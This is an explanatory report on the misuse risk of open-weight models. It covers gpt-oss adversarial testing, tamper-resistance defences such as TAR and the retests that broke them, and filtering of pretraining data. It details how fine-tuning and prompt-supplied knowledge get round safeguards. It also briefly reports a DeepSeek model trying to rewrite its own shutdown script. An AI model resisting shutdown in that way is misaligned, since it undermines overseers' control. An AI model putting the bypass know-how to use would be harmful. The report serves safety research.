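A worst-case test can more easily prove that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because even if the testers fail to make it dangerous, a better-prepared attacker may succeed.

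Besides the main training, OpenAI's researchers tried teaching the model from a stronger model's successful hacking attempts and having it choose the best of several possible next moves. Neither method raised its cybersecurity scores by more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common of many answers did not help. The researchers also found that filtering dangerous biology out of the original training data had made little apparent difference to the model's scores.

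OpenAI lists several reasons it may still have underestimated what a modified model could do. The specialised training data was small and left out important skills. For example, it included many cryptography puzzles but no newly discovered flaws in real software. The model had only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results from systems that split a task among several AI agents. An attacker could also train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

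Repeated attempts also help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on a private computer, but probably not when attacking a live system, because the failures would attract attention.

The larger uncertainty is about tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. People will build better software around gpt-oss and develop cheaper training methods and better datasets. Such software might partly correct the clumsiness that held the model back in the hacking exercises. OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss if a later test showed it to be dangerous.

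OpenAI may also have assumed too weak an attacker. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. A malicious user would benefit from that training without paying for it. This scenario was outside the scope of METR's review.

### The unpublished threshold

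Outsiders can't fully check the first step because OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would classify a model as High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it makes the judgement through a "holistic process". It later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them.

The missing threshold makes it hard to judge how reassuring the comparison with o3 is. METR describes o3 as close to High because it had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published laboratory protocols. A model that does about as well as o3 may therefore be only slightly below the threshold, and a few points on one test could determine whether it reaches it. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, but that product was hosted, so OpenAI could keep safeguards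 around it.

OpenAI submitted its methods for review to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. As a result, it added training data on correcting protocols and a new test that used unpublished protocols. It rejected a proposal to drop the published-protocol test from its criteria, saying that no other test gave the same information.

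However, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

### Many small steps

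Marginal risk depends on what other developers have already published, so the standard becomes easier to meet with every release. Suppose that models become dangerous when they score 70 on a biology test and that the best open-weight model scores 50. Five developers then publish models in turn, each willing to release a model that scores less than five points above the best one already available.

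| Release | Score | Gain over the best available model | Gain over the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 70 | 4 | 20 |

All five releases can pass even if the fifth model is dangerous. Measurement error makes this more likely. Some of the uncertainty ranges in Wallace and colleagues' tests are several points wide, so each developer could honestly report no clear improvement over existing models.

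If the developers had all kept 50 as the baseline, the second model would have failed. But once a model that scores 66 is public, using a fixed baseline to block one that scores 67 protects hardly anyone. Each developer may be right that its own release adds little, and the danger comes from all of them reasoning the same way. An absolute threshold at 70 would stop the fifth developer if it had one and measured accurately.

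Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually push open models to High. OpenAI's own argument included both kinds of risk.

The baseline rose while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better than the unmodified DeepSeek model. Other developers then released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI concluded that these models were advanced enough that gpt-oss would not be a significant step forward. This strengthened the second part of the safety argument, although gpt-oss was no safer than before. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer.

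By September 2026 that baseline was much higher. GLM-5.3 could sometimes write working browser exploits, whereas none of the models in OpenAI's tests had completed a simulated network attack unaided. The two tests are too different to show how much the baseline rose. But a developer who compares a new model with GLM-5.3 could call the new model's marginal risk small even if that model was far more capable than gpt-oss.

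### Releases since gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They add that there are no standard procedures for such tests, so a developer can choose an easy test and add superficial safeguards that pass it. Testing every possible modification would take too many resources, and a model that withstands one kind of modification may not withstand another.

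At least one developer has since reported a similar test. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines described in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* how it had assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its researchers trained versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on biological, chemical and cybersecurity tasks, among others. These versions did no better than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

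From the company's description, its test appears to have been less demanding than OpenAI's. The researchers removed the refusals, but the company does not mention further training to make the models better at dangerous tasks, and it gives no scores. It argued for release mainly on the grounds that the marginal risk was low, because models at least as capable in these areas were "already downloadable". The company did consider whether Inkling would be easier to use or customise than its rivals, which OpenAI's comparison of scores had left out. It also said that its approach would have to change as its models came closer to the frontier.

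DeepSeek went further towards making the comparison a formal rule. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of a policy that requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek assigns the model to one of three levels, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) and 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

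| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against fixed "red lines", and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, with evidence of an adequate margin below the red lines |

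The red lines are an absolute check, but a model at L1 does not need the extra analysis. In the worked example, once a rival had published the model that scores 66, DeepSeek would need only an ordinary evaluation before publishing one that scores 65. The same model would have been at L2 or L3 before the rival's release.

DeepSeek also tests models without the filters that surround its hosted service. This is a useful change, since in an outside test reported by ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without such filters and 12% with them. But a model can still refuse requests when the filters are removed, and press accounts of the policy do not mention fine-tuning. A model can therefore score zero by refusing, as gpt-oss did. The policy's status is also uncertain because the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according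 to 观察者网.

Governments have mostly left the matter to developers. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release because they will have trouble monitoring misuse afterwards. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, with classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities. Developers still set their own safety standards and have no obligation to publish the results, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

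## Training models to resist modification: TAR and its retests

Tests like OpenAI's estimate how dangerous a model could become after someone modifies it. A developer can also try to make modification slow or expensive. Researchers have attempted this by repeatedly attacking a model during training so that it withstands similar attacks after release. The first results for language models were impressive, but other teams who repeated the tests got past most of the protection.

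### An attack inside the training loop

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who has the weights and can change them freely, but can do only a limited amount of fine-tuning, such as 500 steps. In each step, the training software runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once.

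TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge about weapons, for example, the developer first trains the model so that text on dangerous subjects produces random internal activity. A short fine-tuning run would normally undo this. TAR therefore repeats the following cycle, 750 times in the main experiments:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would, to bring the dangerous knowledge back.
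2. Measure how well the attacked copy handles dangerous text.
3. Calculate a change to the original weights that would have made the attack less successful, averaged over several attacks.
4. Calculate another change that preserves the model's performance on ordinary text.
5. Apply both changes to the original model and discard the attacked copies.

The simulated attack is the inner loop, and the whole cycle is the outer loop. Together they look for weights that make this expression as small as possible:

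λ₁ × E[L₁(attack(θ), D₁)] + λ₂ × L₂(θ, D₂)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights |
| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attack |
| E | The average over the simulated attacks |
| D₁ | Text on the dangerous subject |
| L₁ | A number that is low when the attacked model still does badly on D₁ |
| D₂ | Ordinary text |
| L₂ | A number that is low when the model still does well on D₂ |
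| λ₁, λ₂ | How much each term counts |

L₂ has two parts. For each piece of ordinary text x, it adds the model's error in predicting the next word to

‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²,

where h is the model's internal activity and θ₀ stands for the weights before the cycles began. The second part keeps the model's internal processing of ordinary text close to what it was.

Calculating the change in item 3 exactly would require tracing how every step of the attack depended on the starting weights, which would take too much computing. TAR approximates the change by calculating which adjustment to the attacked copy would counter the attack, then applying that adjustment to the original.

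The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of each attack and then fell, so the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model to be uncertain, spreading its predictions over many possible next words. By the end of training, this version resisted the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

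### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They used 3,668 multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks, on which random guessing would score 25%. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and averaged the scores.

| Percentage correct | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
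| No defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Best other defence, after attack | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary subjects, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary subjects, with TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

Under attack, TAR kept scores on the dangerous subjects near the level of guessing, while the other defences lost most of their effect. TAR also lowered scores on ordinary subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Biology is the most demanding test of the three dangerous subjects, because the undefended model knew much more about it than about the other two.

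An average over many attacks can hide the few that work. In a made-up example, if 22 attacks left the biology score at 28% and four restored it to 70%, the average would be 34.5%, close to the 35.2% in the table. An attacker needs only one of those four. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR resisted adapter-style fine-tuning unevenly. This is a serious gap because adapters are the cheapest common way to modify a model.

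TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After attack, an average of 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the rating of the model's conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

### Running the same attacks again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested the biology model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. It repeated three of the original attacks with the original software, five times each, with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

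The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine results. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best outcome. If an attack works one time in five, five independent attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten give 89%.

Qi and colleagues attacked TAR more reliably by switching to widely used training software or slightly altering the training settings. An early version of the TAR model failed even without fine-tuning. Its score rose from about 25% with the standard question format to more than 45% when the testers changed the format and read the full answers. A later version fixed this problem but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

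The retest also casts doubt on whether TAR removes knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on text covering knowledge that TAR is meant to preserve, and its score on the dangerous questions largely recovered. That text should not have taught the model the missing material, so the model probably still had it. They found the same with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests towards random noise. Fine-tuning on about 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour.

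TAR therefore supports a control argument rather than an inability argument, even though a model trained with it scores as low on a knowledge test as a model without the knowledge. A low score is good evidence that an ordinary model lacks the knowledge, but a developer who has used a method like TAR has to fine-tune the model and test it again to establish this.

Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by disrupting an attacker's training in the first few steps. If so, TAR has a milder form of the weakness that led Tamirisa and colleagues to reject the earlier choice of L₁, and the attackers they simulated were too similar to one another to reveal it.

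The claims for TAR have since become more modest. Qi and colleagues quote an early version of the paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps. In a later version, which cites the retest, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

### 21 models and nine attacks

One or two defences may not be representative, so *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison. The University of Waterloo's announcement of the work said that researchers had tampered with all 21 models they tried. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had already added defences, including TAR.

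Hossain and colleagues used nine kinds of attack and searched for the most effective form of each against each model. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this condition, some attacks produced models that complied but had lost most of their ability. One model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

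For every model, at least one attack led to a score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score for its version of Llama 3 by 0.12. But even before any attack, that version got only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

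Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Most barely changed the results of deliberate attacks. TAR reduced the average score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. Two defences ruined the Llama models' general knowledge, and the models still answered harmful requests after an attack.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After tuning, one defence cut the score for a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut the score for a Llama model from 0.39 to 0.22. The same tuned defences left scores of at least 0.82 against the full attack.

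TamperBench measures whether a model still refuses, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues had their best results with restricted knowledge. Qi and colleagues retested that main claim directly, but TamperBench does not. The two studies still reached similar conclusions, and Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, while tests by other teams find that the best methods withstand around several hundred steps. Dan Hendrycks, who helped supervise the work on TAR, is a co-author of that review. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple attacks also defeat TAR and a newer defence.

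### Immunising image generators

Earlier work on image generators used the same idea of attacking the model during training. Zheng and Yeh (2023), who call this immunisation, tested it in *IMMA* on versions of Stable Diffusion from which other researchers' software had erased one object, such as a parachute or a church. Without immunisation, briefly training an adapter brought the object back, and a classifier recognised it in 45.5% of the images, up from 1.3% before the attack. With immunisation, the classifier recognised the object in only 2.2% of the images after the same attack.

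Immunisation also made the model worse at drawing other objects, which the classifier recognised 49.3% of the time instead of 70.6%. Immunisation made less difference for nudity. After an attack on a model with nudity erased, detected nudity was about 60% below the original Stable Diffusion's level without immunisation and about 80% below it with immunisation.

Resistance can also wear off quickly. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) compares ordinary unlearning with a version designed to resist relearning. The scores below measure unsafe content in the model's images. Before any unlearning, the model scored 71.1.

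| Steps of retraining | Ordinary unlearning | Resistant unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 39.4 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 48.6 | 33.8 |
| 200 | 54.2 | 33.8 |
| 300 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

With ordinary unlearning, the score reached 39 after 50 steps. The resistant version took between 200 and 300 steps to reach the same score, so the attacker needed at least four times as much training, though the total was still small.

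The figure of 2,500 steps that Kamachee and colleagues cite comes from *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025). GIFT alternates between preserving the model's ability to draw safe images and damaging its ability to learn a harmful concept. To damage that ability, it increases the model's error on harmful images and also pushes the activity inside the model towards noise. Increasing the error alone may spoil the images but leave information about the concept in the model's inner layers, which later fine-tuning can recover.

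Abdalla and colleagues tried to train their immunised model to produce sexual content and examined its images after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The model produced noise or failed pictures, but could still learn a harmless subject. The evidence at 2,500 steps consists of sample images. The test stopped there, so the defence may last longer. In a separate test with Van Gogh's style, the defence held completely for about 600 steps. The model then began to copy its training pictures, but still could not apply the style to a new subject.

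GIFT seems to avoid much of the damage that IMMA did to other concepts, and it blocked an adapter attack, which its training had not included. But Abdalla and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and TAR looked much stronger in its authors' tests than in anyone else's. A developer therefore should not rely on the 2,500 steps until another team has tried to break GIFT.

### An adapter for one person's face

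None of this does much to prevent someone from making an adapter of a particular person. To train a model to resist learning something, the developer needs examples of it. Sexual images are easy to collect, but the developer has no photographs of a classmate whom somebody will target next year. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the person making the adapter needs only three to five photographs.

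In the closest experiment, Zheng and Yeh immunised a model against learning particular objects, including a purse and a motorbike. They already had pictures of each object when they immunised the model. They also checked that the model could still learn the other objects, and counted this as a success. If faces behave in the same way, a model immunised against one person's face would still learn everyone else's.

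A developer could immunise a model against a list of famous people. However, Zheng and Yeh mostly dealt with one concept at a time, as did Abdalla and colleagues, while Civitai's adapters depicted thousands of different people. Preventing a model from learning any new face would protect private people too, but it would also stop people from making adapters of themselves. None of these papers tests this approach.

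Immunisation is more relevant to the other thing that made Civitai's adapters harmful, the base model's ability to draw sexual images. An adapter trained on images of a clothed actress cannot produce NCII if the base model cannot draw sexual images and resists being trained to. This is an advantage over a filter that the user can delete, but it works only if people use the immunised model instead of Stable Diffusion 1.

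### What a thousand steps cost

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, which makes it hard to know how much protection a result represents. A thousand steps use 8,000 examples at 8 per step but 64,000 at 64 per step, and each step takes far more computing on a large model than on a small one. The amount of data or money an attacker would need is easier to relate to a real attack, but each of these measures has its own problems.

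| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Adjustments to the weights | The cost of one step varies widely |
| Data | Examples the attacker must find or make | People can share datasets, and harmless text may be enough |
| Money | Computing for the successful attack | It may leave out failed attempts and the attacker's own time |

Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the need for training data holds attackers back much. Expertise may be a temporary obstacle, because AI models can increasingly help with the engineering. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the task then is mostly to make the attack cost more.

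Suppose one attempt costs $30 and works one time in five. The attacker will need five attempts on average, which cost $150 in total. If 5,000 people then download the result, the cost is three cents per user. A defence that made the attack a hundred times as expensive would raise the total to $15,000, which is more than most individuals would spend but still only $3 per user. The developer therefore has to deter the best-funded person who is willing to publish the result.

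### When a delay is still a barrier

Qi and colleagues compare tamper resistance with the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover other tools or longer attacks. Qi and colleagues want developers to describe defences for open-weight models in the same way, stating which modifications they tested and for how long.

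A safe that resists a burglar for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police in that time. Nobody is coming to stop a person retraining a model at home, and the attacker can continue the next day. A delay is more useful if the attacker has to rent computers from a company that checks what its customers are doing, or if the developer needs time to finish another protection.

A defence can also keep a business from accidentally weakening a model's refusals when it fine-tunes the model. Since the business is not trying to remove them, resisting a few hundred steps of training could be enough. In TamperBench, one defence reduced the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. The developer would need to test harmless fine-tuning separately, since harmless examples were enough to break RepNoise.

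A defence against deliberate attacks on a model that people will share has to make removing the safeguard very expensive. Creţu and colleagues set the standard at roughly the cost of training a new model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues set a similar one, assuming that an attacker who could spend a large fraction of that amount would build a model without safeguards instead. A defence that holds for several hundred or even several thousand steps falls far short of this standard. The occurrence score for losing the safeguard should therefore stay at 10 in an FMEA that covers all copies.

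A modest amount of extra work would deter more people if each of them had to do it separately. People who make NCII of private individuals often would, because ready-made adapters seldom cover those individuals. An extra day of work for each victim might put off many teenagers. But immunisation works worst in this case, and tools that edit a single photograph require no training by the user at all.

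### The loss to ordinary users

Filling a model's weights with noise would make it resist tampering, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, but would also make it useless. A claim about tamper resistance therefore means little without a broad measure of what the model can still do. Qi and colleagues tested TAR on a wider range of tasks than the original study had and found a more noticeable drop in performance. They also found that the model answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused.

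TAR alters the model's weights, unlike an external filter, and can make the model worse at answering even a student's ordinary question about cells. The student may prefer the undefended Llama 3, which can also be downloaded.

Some users would try to recover the lost ability by fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that training on material TAR was meant to preserve also restored the knowledge it was meant to block. A biology company could therefore undo the safeguard while trying to make the model useful again, and might then publish the improved version without knowing that it had restored the blocked knowledge too. Fine-tuning could not restore dangerous knowledge in the same way if the model had never learned it.

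## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of a language model

TAR and similar methods try to block access to knowledge that a model already has. A developer can instead remove the dangerous material from the training text so that a language model never learns it, much as Stability AI removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with biology related to weapons. The resulting models withstood far more retraining than models with defences added after training, but they could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it.

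### A word list and a classifier

Filtering the training text cannot change a finished model, so the researchers, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained their own from scratch. They designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program checks each document for technical terms on a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data. About 92% of the documents passed at this stage.
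2. A small AI classifier reads the rest, estimates how likely each document is to be dangerous, and removes those above a threshold. A health notice about covering coughs may contain listed terms, but the classifier should keep it.

Checking for words takes little computing, and the classifier processes only a small part of the text. It used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model did.

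O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. Each had 6.9 billion weights, slightly fewer than the Llama model in the TAR experiments, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The main phase of training used 500 billion tokens, and the last phase used 50 billion from more specialised, higher-quality text. For the "strong" filter, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the last. For the "weak" filter, they did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the last, which reduced the share of documents discarded there to 5.0%.

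The classifier therefore judged nearly half of the flagged documents in the last phase acceptable. The strong filter must have discarded a lot of ordinary science along with the dangerous material.

### What the filtered models knew

The main test used the biology questions that Tamirisa and colleagues had used for TAR. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answers alone. This left 868 questions. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the other three.

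The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered the scores further. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues chose it for comparison because an earlier benchmark had found it the hardest defence to undo. They left out TAR because they considered it expensive and delicate.

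Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on general knowledge, common sense, reading, or school and college biology. But the biology test left out virology and medical genetics, because questions on those subjects overlap with the ones that test dangerous knowledge. A virologist would presumably find the filtered models less useful, but the tests do not measure how much less.

Even the unfiltered model was weak. The researchers trained it only until it scored 50% on the full set of biology questions, and it could not compete with leading models of its size. Publishing it would have raised little concern. The experiment therefore tests a method of making models safer but does not show that it made a dangerous model safe.

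### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the documents they had used to compile the word list, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. The researchers estimated that filtering provided more than ten times the resistance of the best defences added after training.

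The attack still used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, whereas Creţu and colleagues wanted an attack to cost about as much as training a new model.

Thousands of steps of harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects either, but circuit breaking soon stopped working under the same training. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology would be a stricter test, because Qi and colleagues restored the dangerous knowledge in TAR's model using text on subjects that TAR was meant to leave intact.

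One attack, which altered the models' internal activity directly, worked better than expected. It raised the multiple-choice scores considerably, but not the scores on the second version of the test. The researchers suspect that it taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than biology.

"Deep Ignorance" also tested mixing deliberately false biology into the last phase of training. This slowed later attacks slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology familiarized the models with the subject's vocabulary.

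### From unlocking to teaching

Refusals support only a control argument, which fails once users remove the refusals. The developer of a filtered model can argue that the knowledge is not in the model. Dombrowski and colleagues' measure multiplies accuracy by compliance, and the model in the earlier example scored 0.665 on it once its refusals were gone. If filtering cut that model's accuracy from 70% to 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, the score would fall to about 0.24, although the model would comply just as often.

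This is an inability argument, so it has to hold after a user retrains the model. The 10,000-step attack tested that, and the filtered models did improve. A developer with such results can claim that the model lacks the knowledge and that a user with this much data and computing cannot fully restore it, though the second claim is about users the developer does not know.

The filter must also catch enough of the dangerous text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some French from phrases scattered through them. A more capable model may need even fewer examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filters, and warn that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run.

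### What the attacker still needs

Computing costs are a minor obstacle to retraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs would cost about $50. Such a run restores only part of the missing knowledge, because the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one afterward, although the paper describes it as reversing the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

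Deep Ignorance predicts that good training data will be harder to get. The set of questions and documents used in the paper cost more than $200,000 to create, though it also covers other subjects. The paper suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and consult experts. Dangerous material may also be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute, but nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

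Suppose a dataset costs $50,000 and each retraining run costs $50. The first attack costs $50,050. If the dataset also works on the next filtered model, attacking that model costs only $50, and anyone who receives a copy of the dataset also pays only for computing. The data is therefore a barrier only until somebody shares it or publishes a retrained model.

The expertise needed to retrain the model reduces the risk somewhat, because someone who can choose the right documents and spot the errors in them probably needs the model's help less than a novice does. But novices could download a model that an expert has retrained, and the expert need not be malicious, as in METR's example of the biology start-up.

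### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found that giving the model the missing information was a much easier way around the filter. They had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who had not read the summary and trivial for one who had. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt.

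Circuit breaking helped here because it impaired the models' ability to use dangerous text even when the prompt contained it. Models with both defences resisted the widest range of attacks. But no model, with either defence or both, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the summary.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues thought this weakness mattered little in practice, because a person who can search for a passage can also read it. O'Brien (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong that autumn, no longer found this convincing. He said he had been thinking of chatbots and had not foreseen agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a search engine. O'Brien can write code himself, but agents that run his experiments day and night help him enormously. Similarly, an attacker who could find and read the papers might still gain a great deal from a system that reads hundreds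 of them, plans the work and corrects mistakes.

Search tools are a particular problem for this kind of filter because most training text comes from the web, where an agent can look for the documents that the developer removed. A developer who hosts the model can monitor its searches, or give only trusted users access to a database of restricted knowledge, but a user who downloads the model chooses its tools.

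The experiment may exaggerate how well a filtered model would do as an agent. Each summary contained the answer, so the model only had to understand a short text. An agent would have to find the right documents, notice when they contradict each other and combine their information, which is harder without any background in the subject. But a much more capable model might fill some gaps by reasoning. One reader of O'Brien's posts argued that a clever model could reconstruct what the filter had removed using only general chemistry and physics. An experiment on models with 6.9 billion weights cannot settle that question. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

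A low score from memory alone is therefore not enough to support an inability argument for a model that people will use as an agent. The developer also has to run the tests with a search tool and relevant documents, and again after fine-tuning.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering works much better on some harms than on others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from their models' training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick with prompts than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either.

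Their explanation is that a laboratory technique is precise knowledge found in few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without knowing anything in particular. It may need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it. Willingness to comply with harmful requests is a tendency of the same kind. If this is right, filtering is well suited to preventing help with weapons research but does little about harassment, or about scam messages, which require little beyond ordinary persuasive writing. Producing sexual imagery may also be such a tendency, since the image generators that Creţu and colleagues trained on filtered data readily relearned a missing concept.

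The subject also has to be broad enough for filtering to work. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrower scientific topics. Perhaps models learn much of the removed content from related material.

Even in biology the results conflict. Filtering made little apparent difference to gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on details of the filter. They cannot compare the cases properly, because developers often don't report how much text they removed. OpenAI also let its modified model search the web in the biology tests, which could have hidden some of the filter's effect.

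Computer security is harder still, because people use much the same skills to attack and defend a system. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) makes a similar point about dual-use science, where dangerous and harmless texts share vocabulary, concepts and explanations of cause and effect. It proposes leaving the dangerous sentences in the training text and putting a marker before each one, so that the model learns to distinguish them from the rest. This could preserve more useful science in a hosted model. But a downloaded model would still have the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and the developer would again have to argue that the model will keep refusing to reveal it.

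### Larger effects that remain cheap to undo

Experiments in 2026 applied the method to other subjects, though in smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues used. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data while trying to keep biology, for models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a useful page would not be lost because of a few medical phrases. Their largest filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one thirtieth of the computing. Both methods had a larger effect in larger models.

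Token filtering also withstood about ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a developer can remove knowledge and still train the model to refuse.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to predict how proteins behave. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Increasing the size of the filtered models improved their predictions about mutations in viral proteins only 36% as much as it did for unfiltered models, but improved predictions about other proteins equally. A single family of viruses accounted for most of the largest model's drop in performance on viral sequences, so an average score may be a poor guide to performance on any particular virus.

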